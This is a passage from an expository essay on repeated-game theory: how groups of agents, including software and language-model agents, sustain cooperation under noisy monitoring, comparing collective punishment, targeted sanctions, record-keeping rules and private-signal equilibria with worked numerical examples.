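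Honest players then receive at least 95% of the agreed payoff, no matter how patient they are, whereas under grim trigger more patient players lose more. However, waiting for more evidence delays detection. Smaller deviations take longer to detect, so players must be more patient for the delayed punishment to deter them. Very small deviations may escape detection, but they gain the cheat very little. Larger groups need a higher limit because each additional player adds another chance of a false alarm.

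The guarantee of detection applies only to stationary deviations, in which a player uses the same wrong probabilities in every round. A player can delay detection by behaving well first, because the score depends on its frequencies over all past rounds. An agent that uses the fast server every time from the start reaches the limit in 11 rounds. If it first divides 1,000 rounds equally between the servers, its score drops to about 0.04, and each new choice barely changes its frequencies. It can then use the fast server about 130 times in a row before the others react. Capitaine and colleagues show that following the strategy is a Nash equilibrium only in the sense that no player gains more than a small margin by planning a stationary deviation from the outset. They do not show that following it remains worthwhile after every possible history.

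Their second version removes both limitations by checking only recent play. The players divide the game into batches, and at the end of each they compare every player's actions in that batch with the agreed probabilities. If the difference is too large, permanent punishment begins. Good behaviour in earlier batches doesn't count in a player's favour, so this version deters deviations of any kind, and it remains close to an equilibrium after all but a small fraction of histories. A player can still gain a little by staying just inside the permitted difference, or by taking the most valuable actions early in a batch and making up for them later.

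But the batch version gives no lasting protection against false punishment. Each batch carries some risk of it, as each ten-round block did in the alarm example. Capitaine and colleagues prove that if all the players randomise and the permitted difference is not too large, an honest group eventually punishes itself with probability one. They argue that this happens late enough, on average, to have little effect on payoffs. However, their proof requires enormous batches. For five players with two actions each and a 10% margin of error, the formula gives about 1.2 million rounds per batch, and the players must expect to play hundreds of millions of rounds. Shorter batches may work in practice, but the theorem doesn't cover them.

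The anytime-valid test better suits agents that expect simple, persistent cheating and must avoid ending cooperation by mistake. Agents facing an opponent that can adapt to the test need the batch version. Permanent punishment is hard to justify in that version because it will eventually fall on an honest group. A pause would make the loss temporary, but Capitaine and colleagues make the punishment permanent in both versions.

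### Tolerating a set number of recorded defections

Agents can also keep a permanent count of bad signals. Clark, Fudenberg and Wolitzky (2020), in *Indirect Reciprocity with Simple Records*, analyse such a rule in a large population of agents who are randomly paired to play the prisoner's dilemma. Each agent has a record of how many times it has defected, which is all its partner can see about it. Occasionally an error adds a defection to the record of an agent that cooperated.

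Under the GrimK rule, two partners cooperate if each has fewer defections on its record than a fixed number K, and otherwise both defect. An agent whose record reaches K stays in bad standing for the rest of its life. But agents leave the population at random and newcomers with clean records replace them, so there are always some cooperators. The punishment follows an individual instead of stopping cooperation everywhere. It still harms others, because an agent in good standing has to defect when it meets one in bad standing, and this defection goes on its own record without the reason for it.

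Agents know their own records, but they don't get the free defection they had in the ten-round blocks, because a defection never drops off the record and using some of the allowance now leaves less for later. K can still be set too low, so that errors eventually put nearly all long-lived agents in bad standing, or too high, so that an agent with a clean record can defect many times before it comes near the limit.

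When lives are long and errors rare, two conditions determine whether GrimK works. Let μ be the share of agents in good standing.

For the rule to work, a newcomer must prefer to cooperate with a cooperative partner. If it defects, it gains g and uses up one unit of its allowance. An honest agent adds to its record mainly by meeting partners in bad standing, so each unit lasts 1/(1 − μ) rounds on average, and each of those rounds is worth μ. But the lost unit matters only if the newcomer lives long enough to exhaust its whole allowance, which happens with probability 1 − μ. The expected loss is therefore μ, and the rule deters cheating if g < μ.

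The other condition concerns an agent that is one defection short of K and meets a partner in bad standing. The rule requires it to defect, even though this ends its own good standing. If it cooperated instead, it would lose ℓ but keep future payoffs worth μ/(1 − μ) on average. It follows the rule only if ℓ exceeds that value, which is equivalent to μ < ℓ/(1 + ℓ).

Both conditions can hold only if

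g < ℓ/(1 + ℓ),

and the largest possible share in good standing is then ℓ/(1 + ℓ). With g at 0.5, ℓ must be more than 1, so GrimK fails if ℓ is also 0.5, however patient the agents are. With ℓ at 2.5, up to 71% of agents can be in good standing, which means that both partners cooperate in about half of all meetings. Clark and colleagues also prove that in this limit no other rule under which bad standing is permanent can support a larger share.

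The choice of K can make a large difference when lives are short. In one example from Clark, Fudenberg and Wolitzky (2019), *Simple Records Support Robust Indirect Reciprocity*, an earlier version of the paper, agents live for five rounds on average and errors affect 2% of cooperative actions. If K is 1 and everyone follows the rule, the share in good standing settles at 25%, because one bad meeting spoils an agent's record for life. If K is 2, the share settles at 98.6% if everyone starts with a clean record, but at only 65% if everyone starts with a bad one. However, the paper's formula for incentives shows that the 98.6% outcome is vulnerable to cheating once g exceeds about 0.41, because so few agents exhaust their allowance that a newcomer has little reason to protect its own.

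Better records can remove much of the difficulty. Clark, Fudenberg and Wolitzky (2021) show in *Record-Keeping and Cooperation in Large Societies* that if records also include how each partner behaved, the population can distinguish a justified defection from an unprovoked one. It can then sustain cooperation without the condition on ℓ, provided that lives are long and errors are rare. The records don't need to include how the partners' own earlier partners behaved.

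All these rules work only if agents cannot escape their records. Clark, Fudenberg and Wolitzky (2019), in *Robust Cooperation with First-Order Information*, find that when records show only an agent's own actions and agents can erase them, no cooperation survives in a strict equilibrium, one in which every agent strictly prefers to follow its strategy. A software agent that can open a new account after each defection would be able to escape its record in much the same way.

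GrimK also has a version for groups, in which an agent contributes to a shared project only if all its current partners are in good standing. Clark and colleagues show that this rule can sustain cooperation when an agent gives up much less by contributing if the others contribute too. But a single bad record stops the whole group from contributing in that round, and larger groups are more likely to contain one.

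## Group size, and punishing everyone or only the suspect

A pact that punishes everyone for one member's bad signal becomes more fragile as the group grows, because each new member adds another chance of error. Consider a group of N agents, each with its own public report. An agent that cooperates gets a bad report 2% of the time, an agent that defects gets one 60% of the time, and errors are independent across agents. The rates and payoffs are the same as in the earlier example, but the rates now apply to each agent instead of the whole group.

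### One bad report ends cooperation for all

Suppose that any bad report counts as an alarm for the whole group. An honest group avoids an alarm only if all N reports are good, so the false alarm rate is

p = 1 − 0.98ᴺ.

If one agent defects, its own report is good 40% of the time and the others' reports must all be good as well, so an alarm sounds with probability

q = 1 − 0.4 × 0.98ᴺ⁻¹.

The earlier formula for the best value of a collective pact, 1 − g/(q/p − 1), gives the last column of the table. It applies when the agents choose the mildest punishment that deters and are patient enough for the threat to work.

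| Agents | False alarms per round | Likelihood ratio | Best value of the pact |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4% | 15 | 0.97 |
| 5 | 10% | 6.6 | 0.91 |
| 10 | 18% | 3.6 | 0.81 |
| 20 | 33% | 2.2 | 0.58 |
| 38 | 54% | 1.5 | 0.02 |
| 50 | 64% | 1.3 | Does not deter |
| 100 | 87% | 1.1 | Does not deter |

With 100 agents, an honest group sets off an alarm in 87% of rounds, and a group with one cheat does so in 95%. Cheating therefore raises the risk of an alarm by only 8 percentage points. In groups of 39 or more, the ratio of the alarm rate with one cheat to the honest rate is below the earlier limit of 1 + g, or 1.5, so even permanently ending cooperation after every alarm does not deter cheating.

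Grim trigger does badly long before that. With ten agents and δ = 0.99, it still deters defection, but the first false alarm comes after five or six rounds on average, and the pact is worth only 0.05.

### A sanction for the suspect alone

A targeted sanction, such as a fine or a short suspension, penalizes only the agent that a bad report concerns. An agent has a 60% chance of the penalty if it defects and a 2% chance if it doesn't, a likelihood ratio of 30, and reports about other agents don't affect these chances. The penalty must be worth 0.86 of a round, as in the original example, and honest agents lose 0.017 a round to false reports. A targeted sanction is therefore worth 0.98 to each agent whether the group has two members or 2,000.

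This assumes that punishing one agent does not hurt the rest. In a group of 100, about two honest agents get a bad report every round, so the side effects of punishing them matter. If the group loses only the suspended agent's share of the joint work, the average loss roughly doubles, to about 0.035, regardless of group size. But if the agents work in a chain, each needing the previous one's output, suspending one stops them all and effectively punishes the whole group.

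Fines avoid the problem because the other agents can share the money. On average, an honest agent then receives as much as it pays, and the group loses nothing. However, each agent profits when another gets a bad report, so the group must make sure its members can't influence the reports.

### How much information a large group needs

Sugaya and Wolitzky study this problem in general. In their model, each player's action leads to a partly random individual outcome, and everyone sees a public signal that depends only on these outcomes. They assume independent noise, which means that chance affects each player's outcome separately and that every possible outcome has at least some minimum probability, whatever the player does.

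In their opening example, the players see one signal per round, from which they learn whether everyone cooperated. Without noise, this signal is enough to support cooperation in a group of any size, because a single defection always changes it. But if each player sometimes defects by accident, at least one player in a large group almost always does, so one player's deliberate choice almost never changes the signal. For a given discount factor, the amount of information needed to support cooperation then grows in proportion to the number of players.

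They measure that information by channel capacity, which here is the most that the signal can be expected to reduce an observer's uncertainty about the individual outcomes. A signal with M possible values has a capacity of at most log₂ M bits. A count of fish between 0 and 100 therefore provides at most 6.7 bits, whether five agents are fishing or 5,000, while a separate good-or-bad report on each agent can provide up to one bit per agent.

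If C is the capacity, cooperation is impossible when (1 − δ)N/C is large. More exactly, take the most that each player could gain in a round by departing from its equilibrium play, and average this over the players. In any Nash equilibrium the average is at most

√(δ/(1 − δ) × C/N) × κ × ū,

where ū is the range of possible payoffs in a round and κ depends only on the noise. (If every outcome has a probability of at least π, κ is √2(1 − 2π)/π.) The expression under the root is the number of further rounds the players expect, multiplied by the information per player. When it is small, the players can have little to gain by cheating, which means that they are already behaving almost as they would in a one-shot game.

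A market price, a fish count or a team's total output has a capacity that does not grow with the group, so patience must grow at least in proportion to N. On eBay or Airbnb, each member has its own rating, so total capacity grows with the membership, and this limit does not require more patience from large groups than from small ones. Sugaya and Wolitzky also show that the limit holds if only a mediator sees the signal and privately tells the players what to do, so keeping a tally secret cannot make up for a signal that contains too little information.

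The bound is loose for any particular group. With a one-bit signal, 2% noise, δ at 0.99 and payoffs between −0.5 and 1.5, it rules out full cooperation only above about five million agents. This is because the bound has to hold for every possible strategy, and most strategies would fail in smaller groups. It is useful for showing how the requirements grow with group size.

The bound also concerns the average temptation, which may be small even in a large group. In another of their examples, many buyers deal with one seller, who can save money by delivering low quality. Only the seller is tempted to cheat, so the buyers need to watch no one else. If the seller delivers low quality by accident 2% of the time, the buyers can threaten to stop buying with some probability after each low-quality delivery. This keeps about 98% of the value of trade for any number of buyers, once δ reaches about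 0.52. Although all the buyers join in the punishment, a larger group does no harm because the evidence concerns the one party who might cheat.

### Why a more lenient threshold does not rescue large groups

Tolerating some bad reports can repair the 100-agent pact. Together, 100 honest agents produce an average of two bad reports per round, so the group could punish everyone only when there are six or more. At δ = 0.99, this raises the pact's value from 0 to 0.61. As groups grow larger, however, this leniency soon requires too much patience from the agents.

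Suppose 1,000 agents produce an average of 20 bad reports in an honest round, and 21 bad reports trigger punishment of the whole group. An agent is pivotal, meaning its report decides whether the group is punished, only when the others produce exactly 20 bad reports. This happens 9% of the time. Defecting makes an agent's own report 58 percentage points more likely to be bad, so it raises the chance of punishment by about 5 points. To outweigh a gain of 0.5, the punishment must take away about 9.6 rounds' worth of cooperation. But an honest group reaches 21 bad reports 44% of the time, so its members would lose, on average, more than four rounds' worth of cooperation per round, when each round provides only one.

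With a threshold of 37, the group is falsely punished in only 0.036% of rounds, and an agent is pivotal in 0.033%. These chances are almost equal, whereas at 21 the first was about five times the second. Deterrence is now only just possible. The punishment must take away the benefit of about 2,600 rounds of cooperation. Honest agents then lose an average of 0.94 of each round's benefit to false punishment, so the pact is worth 0.06 per round. At that rate, agents can lose 2,600 rounds' benefit only if they expect to play about 43,000 more rounds. No other threshold requires fewer. At 45, the pact would be worth 0.34 per round, but the agents would have to expect about 2.5 million more rounds.

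Sugaya and Wolitzky derive the general result from two requirements:

(chance of being pivotal) × (size of the punishment) ≥ gain from defecting

(chance that an honest group fails the test) × (size of the punishment) ≤ range of payoffs in a round

The first condition makes the punishment deter, and the second keeps honest agents from losing more than they have. Together they require that the chance of being pivotal not be too small compared with the chance of failing. A large group can't meet this requirement when the threshold for failing is near the average number of bad reports, because the chance of failing is then around one half, while the chance of getting one particular number of bad reports shrinks in proportion to 1/√N.

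Moving the threshold far from the average raises the chance of being pivotal relative to the chance of failing, because most groups that fail then do so by a narrow margin. If the threshold lies z standard deviations from the average, this ratio is roughly z/√N, up to a constant, so z must grow in proportion to √N to keep the ratio from shrinking. But the height of the bell curve at that distance is proportional to e^(−z²/2), so the chance of being pivotal then falls exponentially with N, and the punishment must grow exponentially to compensate. The punishment can't exceed the loss of all future cooperation, which is worth about 1/(1 − δ) rounds, so 1/(1 − δ) must grow exponentially too.

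The table applies this to the running example, using for each group the threshold that requires the least patience.

| Agents | Bad reports that trigger punishment | Further rounds the agents must expect |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 1.3 |
| 50 | 2 | 6 |
| 100 | 4 | 15 |
| 200 | 8 | 55 |
| 500 | 19 | 920 |
| 1,000 | 37 | 43,000 |
| 2,000 | 74 | 38 million |

In the larger groups, the number of further rounds that agents need to expect doubles with about every 100 agents added. Agents with δ at 0.99 expect 99 further rounds, which is enough for a group of 200 but far too few for 500. With a targeted sanction, they need to expect only 0.9 of a round, whatever the group's size.

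The theorem applies not only to thresholds but to all equilibria in which the players' prospects rise and fall together in fixed proportions. Sugaya and Wolitzky called these team equilibria in February 2026 and renamed them co-linear equilibria in April. The theorem also allows for two camps, one gaining whenever the other loses. No such equilibrium sustains more than roughly one-shot behaviour unless 1/(1 − δ) is exponentially large relative to N. More detailed evidence doesn't help, because even if the group sees every individual outcome perfectly, under the best collective pact it uses this information only to decide whether to punish everyone.

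Agents patient enough to meet the exponential requirement can cooperate, so the requirement is not just an artefact of the proof. They can do so by punishing everyone only when every report is bad, provided that cooperators' reports are good often enough. In the running example, this rule has a likelihood ratio of 30 at any N, but three agents would need a punishment worth more than 2,000 rounds, and five would need one worth more than five million.

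The theorem assumes that everyone sees the signals as they arrive, so a monitor could get around it by keeping the tally secret for 1,000 rounds, as in the ten-round blocks described earlier. Over those rounds, a group of 1,000 honest agents would collect an average of 20,000 bad reports, with a standard deviation of 140. If the monitor announced only whether there had been 20,350 or more, a punishment of about 7,600 rounds would deter every plan of cheating, and honest agents would lose around 5% of the value of cooperation. Agents who expected to play 10,000 more rounds could make that threat, whereas with public reports they would need to expect 43,000. Secrecy would help far more in still larger groups. But the monitor would have to keep the tally from all 1,000 agents throughout, and a monitor with a separate report on each agent could punish only the suspects instead.

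### Auditing a few agents at random

A large group can use individual evidence without checking everyone. Suppose a group of 1,000 audits each agent with a probability of 5% per round, or about 50 audits a round, and penalises only agents whose audits turn out badly. A cooperator gets a bad audit in 0.1% of rounds and a defector in 3%, so the likelihood ratio is still 30. The penalty must be 20 times as large as before, about 17 rounds, to make up for the rarer checks, but cooperators incur it one-twentieth as often. The value of the arrangement stays at 0.98, and the agents need to expect only 18 further rounds, compared with 43,000 under the collective pact, even though that pact used all 1,000 reports in every round.

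Sugaya and Wolitzky prove that random auditing does nearly as well as the best possible monitoring with the same channel capacity. Cooperation is impossible when (1 − δ)N/C is large, and random auditing supports it when (1 − δ)N log N/C is small, so the two conditions differ only by a factor of log N. In the 2021 version of the paper, they conclude that a large group can more feasibly sustain contributions to a public good by checking a few members at random than by measuring the total contributed. They leave open whether monitoring players jointly could do slightly better.

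The factor log N arises because the general construction does not always target individual players. Over a long block of rounds, each player builds up rewards and penalties that depend only on its own signals. Occasionally a player's total becomes too extreme for the next block to deliver. That player then has no reason to keep cooperating, and everyone's behaviour changes for the rest of the block. This is more likely to happen to someone when there are more players, so the blocks must be longer. With capacity fixed, the patience required still grows only slightly faster than linearly with N.

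Large human organisations seem to prefer targeted sanctions. Sugaya and Wolitzky cite the Federation of Quebec Maple Syrup Producers, a legal cartel of more than 7,000 producers that accounts for over 90% of Canadian maple syrup. It monitors each member's sales. A producer who breaks the rules may have their sugar shack searched and their syrup impounded, and can face fines, legal action and finally the loss of the farm. Members do not appear to fear a price war, which would punish everyone. They argue that the fishing, farming and herding communities whose shared resources the political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied also favour targeted sanctions.

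The cartel is suggestive evidence, but the government backs it, whereas agents in a repeated game can threaten each other only through their future dealings. The example shows how one very large group keeps its members in line, but not what would have happened under a collective threat. Sugaya and Wolitzky predict that targeted sanctions have an advantage when information is scarce, but they describe this prediction as new and still in need of testing.

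### Telling one agent's deviation from another's

To punish only the suspect, a group needs signals that differ according to who cheated. *The Folk Theorem with Imperfect Public Information* (Fudenberg, Levine and Maskin, 1994) formalizes this. Its central condition is that the players have some way of playing in which, for any two of them, no deviation by one produces the same probabilities of public outcomes as a deviation by the other. Under conditions of this kind, sufficiently patient players can achieve any feasible payoffs that give each more than it could secure on its own, even with noisy signals.

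The fish count fails this test because, if one agent takes ten units too many, the count has the same probabilities whichever agent it was. If two agents instead fish in separate bays with separate counts, overfishing by one makes a low count more likely only in its own bay, so the probabilities of the two counts depend on who overfished. A low count still doesn't prove overfishing, because the fish may have bred badly. But the agents can respond by moving some of next year's catch from the suspect to the other agent, and an honest agent's gains in some years then offset its losses in others.

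The partnership studied by Radner and colleagues fails the test as well, since a failed enterprise contains no hint about which partner slackened.

Signals must be informative enough for the size of the group, though they don't have to identify a culprit with certainty. Sugaya and Wolitzky point out that conditions like that of Fudenberg and colleagues usually hold whatever the number of players. They also note that the classic result fixes the group and then lets patience increase without limit, so it doesn't show how much more evidence a group of 1,000 needs than a group of ten. Their own positive theorem has stricter requirements. Each player must have a separate signal that is independent of the other signals given the players' conduct, and detection must not depend on extremely rare signals.

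For software agents, separate evidence often comes from logs that record which agent made each request, or from permissions that tie each action to an account. The operator chooses whether to set these up. If the operator records only the total load on a shared server, the agents can only punish everyone or no one.

### When a group penalty is the better choice

Economists have a well-known argument for group penalties when nobody can measure individual contributions. Holmstrom (1982), in *Moral Hazard in Teams*, analysed a team whose members choose how hard to work when only their total output can be observed. Border (2004) explains the difficulty in lecture notes on that article, also titled *Moral hazard in teams*. At the efficient level of effort, producing one more unit of output takes a member about one unit's worth of effort. A member who slackens so that output falls by one unit therefore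 saves about one unit's worth of effort, and to deter this, that member's pay must fall by at least one unit. Since nobody knows who slackened, everyone's pay must fall by that much. In a team of five, total pay must therefore fall by at least five units, but there is only one unit less to share.

No rule that always distributes the whole output can therefore support efficient effort. The team has to be willing to throw output away or give it to an outsider. A simple group penalty then works: each member receives a bonus larger than the cost of their effort if output reaches the efficient level, and nothing otherwise. A member who slackens while the others work loses the bonus, which is worth more than the effort saved. Holmstrom saw this as a reason for firms to have owners who don't do the work, because they can impose penalties that the workers could not impose by dividing the output among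 themselves.

The argument holds for a team of any size because, in Border's version, effort determines output exactly, so honest members never miss the target and are never penalized. The results on large groups differ because they include noise. If each member's work can fail by chance, a large team will often miss a target that depends on everyone's success, and the bonus scheme becomes much like the pact that punishes any bad report. A looser target has the same problem as a lenient threshold.

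A group penalty also exposes people to risk. Rasmusen (1987), in *Moral Hazard in Risk-Averse Teams*, showed that Holmstrom's scheme does not generally produce efficient effort when the members dislike risk. He proposed a "massacre" contract, which punishes all members but one when output is low, without trying to find the culprit. The contract distributes the whole output, and it can achieve efficiency in more cases than any other contract that does so.

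Collective pacts can work even in large groups if noise is rare. If each cooperator got a bad report once in 10,000 rounds instead of once in 50, the pact that reacts to any bad report could deter defection in groups of up to about 7,900 agents, instead of 38. With 100 agents, it would be worth 0.99. As a rule of thumb, with g at 0.5 and these detection rates, this pact can deter defection only if the whole group averages fewer than about 0.8 false reports per round.

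The theorem also does not apply to small groups, because it concerns what happens as N grows. For five agents with 2% noise, the collective pact is worth 0.91 and targeted sanctions are worth 0.98, so the collective pact is better if monitoring individuals uses up more than 7% of the value of cooperation. People in at least one laboratory experiment did cooperate under collective punishment. With 20 agents the gap is 0.40, so monitoring would have to use up more than 40% of the value of cooperation to justify punishing everyone.

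### Agents that make the same mistakes

The calculations so far assume that errors are independent, which is questionable when the agents are copies of one model. If all the copies misread an ambiguous instruction in the same way, their reports will all be bad in the same round. In the extreme case, a shared error makes every report bad in 2% of rounds, and there are no other false reports. An honest group of any size then has a false alarm rate of 2%, and the collective pact works as well with 1,000 agents as it did in the original example.

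Errors that are only partly shared also help. If nine-tenths of the false reports come from shared errors and the rest affect agents independently, the pact that reacts to any bad report can be an effective deterrent in groups of up to about 380 agents. Whether copies of a language model err together is an empirical question. They often choose their outputs partly at random, which adds independent noise even when their weights are identical.

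Sugaya and Wolitzky allow for some dependence in their general limit. If noise is shared within groups of K players but independent between groups, the capacity C in the condition becomes KC. Small clusters of similar agents therefore change little. But if K equals the total number of players, N, the bound no longer depends on N, so it doesn't imply that large groups need more information. They leave open whether a version of their results holds under a suitable weaker assumption.

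Shared errors do not make collective punishment the better choice, though, because they also improve targeted sanctions. If 1,000 reports go bad at once, a common fault is much more likely than 1,000 defections, and the group can ignore them. If one report is bad and 999 are good, the evidence against that agent is stronger than it would be with independent noise. Holmstrom's article also analyses the value of relative performance evaluation, which means judging members by comparison with one another. Such comparisons remove the noise that everyone shares, but they still require a separate report on each agent.

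## When agents see different signals

The pacts described so far rely on signals that all the agents can see. Agents may instead see different signals. If nine agents each watch a tenth, and each independently notices a defection with probability 0.6, all nine notice it only about 1% of the time (0.6⁹). All nine miss it even more rarely, so they are split about 99% of the time. If their pact tells everyone to stop cooperating after a defection, about five will usually stop while the rest keep cooperating, not knowing why the five are defecting. Shigenaka, Yamamoto and colleagues (2016) write in *Achieving Sustainable Cooperation in Generalized Prisoner's Dilemma with Observation Errors* that such agents have no common understanding of whom to punish or when punishment should start and end.

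Better signals would reduce the disagreement. But private observation also weakens the agents' incentive to punish at all, and better signals don't solve that.

### Why an agent ignores its own evidence

Two agents, A and B, have the payoffs of the running example and agree to follow grim trigger. Each sees a bad signal 2% of the time if the other cooperated and 60% of the time if the other defected, and their errors are independent.

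Suppose A sees a bad signal in the first round. If A believes that B is following the pact, it knows that B cooperated and that the signal must be an error. It also knows there is a 98% chance that B saw a good signal and plans to keep cooperating. If A now punishes B, it gains 0.5 but will probably lose B's cooperation permanently. A would face the same choice after a good signal, and the pact works only if A prefers to cooperate in that case. So A ignores the bad signal and cooperates.

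B can work this out. If A ignores bad signals in the first round, B can defect in that round without being punished, and so can A. The pact therefore fails in the first round.

Jehiel and Samuelson (2021) make this argument in *The Analogical Foundations of Cooperation* and stress that it holds however precise the signals are. Even if a signal is wrong only once in a million rounds, an agent that is certain its partner cooperated will attribute a bad signal to that rare error. After a public alarm, the agents also know that nobody cheated, but each stops cooperating because it expects the others to stop. A private signal gives A no reason to expect B to stop.

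Strategies other than grim trigger have this problem too. Matsushima proved in 1991 that if the players' errors are independent and nobody randomises, then in general they can only play an equilibrium of the one-shot game in every round (described in Sekiguchi, 2000, *On the Role of Mixed Strategies in Repeated Games with Imperfect Private Monitoring*). In the prisoner's dilemma, this means they always defect.

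Punishment is more credible when errors tend to affect both agents at once, because A's bad signal is then evidence that B saw one too. Suppose each signal is wrong 2% of the time. After seeing a bad signal, A would put the chance that B saw a good one at 98% if errors were independent, but at only 50% if half of them affected both agents. Bhaskar and Obara (2000) show in *Belief-Based Equilibria in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma with Private Monitoring* that ordinary grim trigger can work if errors are correlated enough, provided the agents aren't so patient that A would rather gamble that B noticed nothing.

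### Defecting on purpose so that a bad signal means something

A is certain that B cooperated, so it ignores its signal. *Efficiency in repeated prisoner's dilemma with private monitoring* (Sekiguchi, 1997) removes that certainty by having each player secretly choose between grim trigger and permanent defection at the start, with a small probability of choosing defection. A bad signal in the first round may then reflect an actual defection.

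Suppose signals are wrong 1% of the time in either direction, δ is 0.35, and g and ℓ are both 0.5. By Bhaskar and Obara's formulas, each agent should begin as a permanent defector with probability 4.2%. After a bad first signal, A thinks B is 81% likely to be a permanent defector and 18% likely to cooperate in the next round. A would continue cooperating only if the chance of B cooperating were at least 96%, so it punishes. After a good first signal, that chance is 99%, and A cooperates. The arrangement is worth 0.94 to each agent.

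Patience makes the agents reluctant to punish. At δ = 0.99, A has so much to lose that it would keep cooperating even if B had only a 2% chance of still being cooperative, so it would rarely carry out the threat. The agents can correct this by using a shared lottery to disregard past play and start over after 65% of rounds. They then behave as if δ were 0.35, and the value stays at 0.94. Without a lottery, they can use a method from Ellison (1994), *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Anonymous Random Matching*. They treat rounds 1, 105, 209 and so on as one game, rounds 2, 106, 210 and so on as another, and let a breakdown in one game affect only that game. Obara (1999) extends the mixture of grim trigger and permanent defection to larger groups whose signals are almost perfect.

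These equilibria require agents to defect deliberately, and at just the right rate. Jehiel and Samuelson object that the equilibria can depend on finely tuned beliefs with no clear source. In their own model, players learn what to expect from a record of earlier games, which shows what people did but not what signals they saw. Some of those games were short relationships in which everyone defected from the start. A player who relies on the record therefore expects a little defection from any partner and treats a bad signal as evidence of it. Cooperation then depends on players mistakenly applying the record's averages to a long relationship in which their partner starts by cooperating.

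### How one error spreads through a community

Observation is most private in a community whose members meet at random and don't know whom they are meeting. *Social Norms and Community Enforcement* (Kandori, 1992) showed that such a community can sustain cooperation even if each member knows only its own experience. Any agent that meets a defector defects against everyone from then on, so defection spreads until it reaches the agent that started it.

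An error spreads the same way. In a community of 100, one defecting agent becomes two after one round and about four after two. Roughly half the community is defecting after six rounds, and nearly all of it after nine. Kandori acknowledged that this norm necessarily punishes the innocent and that a little noise destroys cooperation completely (quoted in Sugaya and Wolitzky, 2020, *Do a Few Bad Apples Spoil the Barrel?*).

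An agent may also be unwilling to pass the punishment on. Pei (2023) explains the problem in *Lecture 16*, notes for a course at Northwestern University. An agent that meets a defector in the first round believes that hardly anyone else is affected yet. Defecting would help destroy a community that is still almost entirely cooperative, so the agent may prefer to cooperate and slow the damage. Kandori's result therefore requires ℓ to be large enough that an agent loses too much by cooperating with a possible defector. In big communities, ℓ has to be implausibly large.

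Ellison solves this by making the punishment milder. After each round, a public lottery may trigger an amnesty, and everyone returns to cooperation. Amnesties must be rare enough that no agent wants to start a wave of defection, but frequent enough that an agent caught up in a wave doesn't try to stop it. Both are possible because an additional defector does less harm when others are already defecting. If the chance of an amnesty makes an agent indifferent about defecting first, that agent will strictly prefer to defect once a wave has begun.

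By a rough calculation, 100 agents with g at 0.5 and δ at 0.99 need an amnesty about every six rounds. If each agent defects by accident once in 10,000 rounds, the community has an accident about once every 100 rounds, and each one loses it about as much payoff as two rounds of full cooperation would produce. Ellison was therefore right that contagious punishment need not be extremely fragile. But at the 2% error rate of the running example, two agents would err in an average round, and nearly half the community would be defecting within four rounds of each amnesty.

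Fudenberg and Wolitzky measure the loss from contagion in *Noise-Tolerant Community Enforcement and the Strength of Small Stakes* (2024). Their agents can see whether a partner's earlier projects succeeded, but not who was to blame for a failure. A project always fails if either partner defects, and sometimes fails when both cooperate. Under the best rule they find, an agent defects permanently after only some of its failures. They consider only equilibria in which two partners never settle for mutual defection when both would do better by cooperating. The table applies their formula for long-lived agents with g at 0.5, and compares it with the earlier formula for two agents that always work together.

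| Honest projects that fail | Value in a community | Value in a fixed pair |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| 5% | 0.88 | 0.97 |
| 10% | 0.69 | 0.94 |
| 12% | 0 | 0.93 |

The community does worse because a failed project there turns an agent into a defector, which then spoils projects with innocent partners. Once more than one in nine honest projects fail, the community can't sustain any cooperation.

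Agents that always defect do even more damage than occasional errors, since an amnesty doesn't change their behaviour. Sugaya and Wolitzky prove that if the number of such agents is unpredictable, cooperation in an anonymous community disappears as the community grows, however patient the other agents are. With the payoffs in the running example and a 1% chance that any given agent is a permanent defector, their bound caps the average payoff at 0.12 in a community of 10,000 and 0.04 in one of 100,000. An ordinary agent could imitate a permanent defector, and it will refrain only if one more defector would noticeably reduce everyone's cooperation. But when there might be 90 defectors or 110, cooperation can't fall noticeably with each additional one, so very little cooperation can be sustained.

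In some markets, contagion doesn't work even without noise. In Pei's example, a buyer who receives poor goods from one seller has no reason to refuse to buy from the next, who is probably honest, because the buyer would only lose a good purchase. Deb and González-Díaz (2019) solve this problem by delaying the punishment. Cheated buyers keep buying until an agreed date, by which time they expect so many others to have been cheated that refusing to buy is in their own interest.

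### Reporting signals to one another

The most direct remedy is for the agents to tell each other what they saw. Suppose all nine watchers report every round, and each mistakenly sees a bad signal in 2% of honest rounds. If they act only when at least three of them report a bad signal, they catch 97.5% of defections and raise a false alarm in about 0.06% of honest rounds. By sharing reports, the watchers reach agreement and have far better evidence than any one of them has alone.

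However, the watchers need a reason to report truthfully. If three bad reports end cooperation for everyone, a watcher that expects the tenth agent to cooperate will treat its own bad signal as an error. Reporting it could trigger a punishment that the watcher would suffer too, so it says nothing, and the pact unravels as before. The agents can prevent this by penalising only the tenth agent and ensuring that watchers neither gain nor lose from their reports. The watchers then have no incentive either to lie or to tell the truth, and language model agents may report falsely anyway.

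In theory, communication solves much of the problem. Sekiguchi credits Compte (1998) and Kandori and Matsushima (1998) with strong results for games where players can communicate, including a counterpart of the folk theorem that Fudenberg, Levine and Maskin proved for public signals.

Communication also helps large communities deal with permanent defectors, provided that agents can recognise one another. In Sugaya and Wolitzky's model, partners exchange blacklists before they play, and each defects only against agents on its list. Without these exchanges, an agent learns only whether its current partner cooperated, so information about defectors spreads slowly, and cooperation is impossible when (1 − δ)√N is large. With blacklists, cooperation is possible when (1 − δ) log N is small. For 10,000 agents, √N is 100 and log N is about 9, so the agents can be much less patient. These conditions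 show only how the required patience grows with N, not the exact thresholds.

### Punishing without knowing what the others saw

Agents that can't communicate can use strategies that form a belief-free equilibrium, a concept that Ely, Hörner and Olszewski analysed in 2005. Each agent's strategy is then a best response whatever signals the others have received, so the agent doesn't have to guess whether they are about to punish.

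The running example has a simple equilibrium of this kind for two agents. If ℓ is 0.5, cooperating always costs an agent 0.5 and gives its partner 1.5, whatever the partner does. Suppose each agent cooperates after a good signal, and after a bad one defects for a round with probability d. An agent that cooperates reduces the chance of a bad signal by 0.58, and so becomes more likely to receive 1.5 in the next round. This gain exactly offsets the cost of cooperating if

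0.5 = 0.99 × 0.58 × 1.5 × d,

which makes d about 0.58 (the two 0.58s are a coincidence). Each agent is then indifferent between cooperating and defecting in every round, so it is willing to follow the rule after any signal. The arrangement is worth 0.983, as much as the best collective pact that responds to each public alarm as it comes. A false alarm usually costs one round of one agent's cooperation, and nothing collapses.

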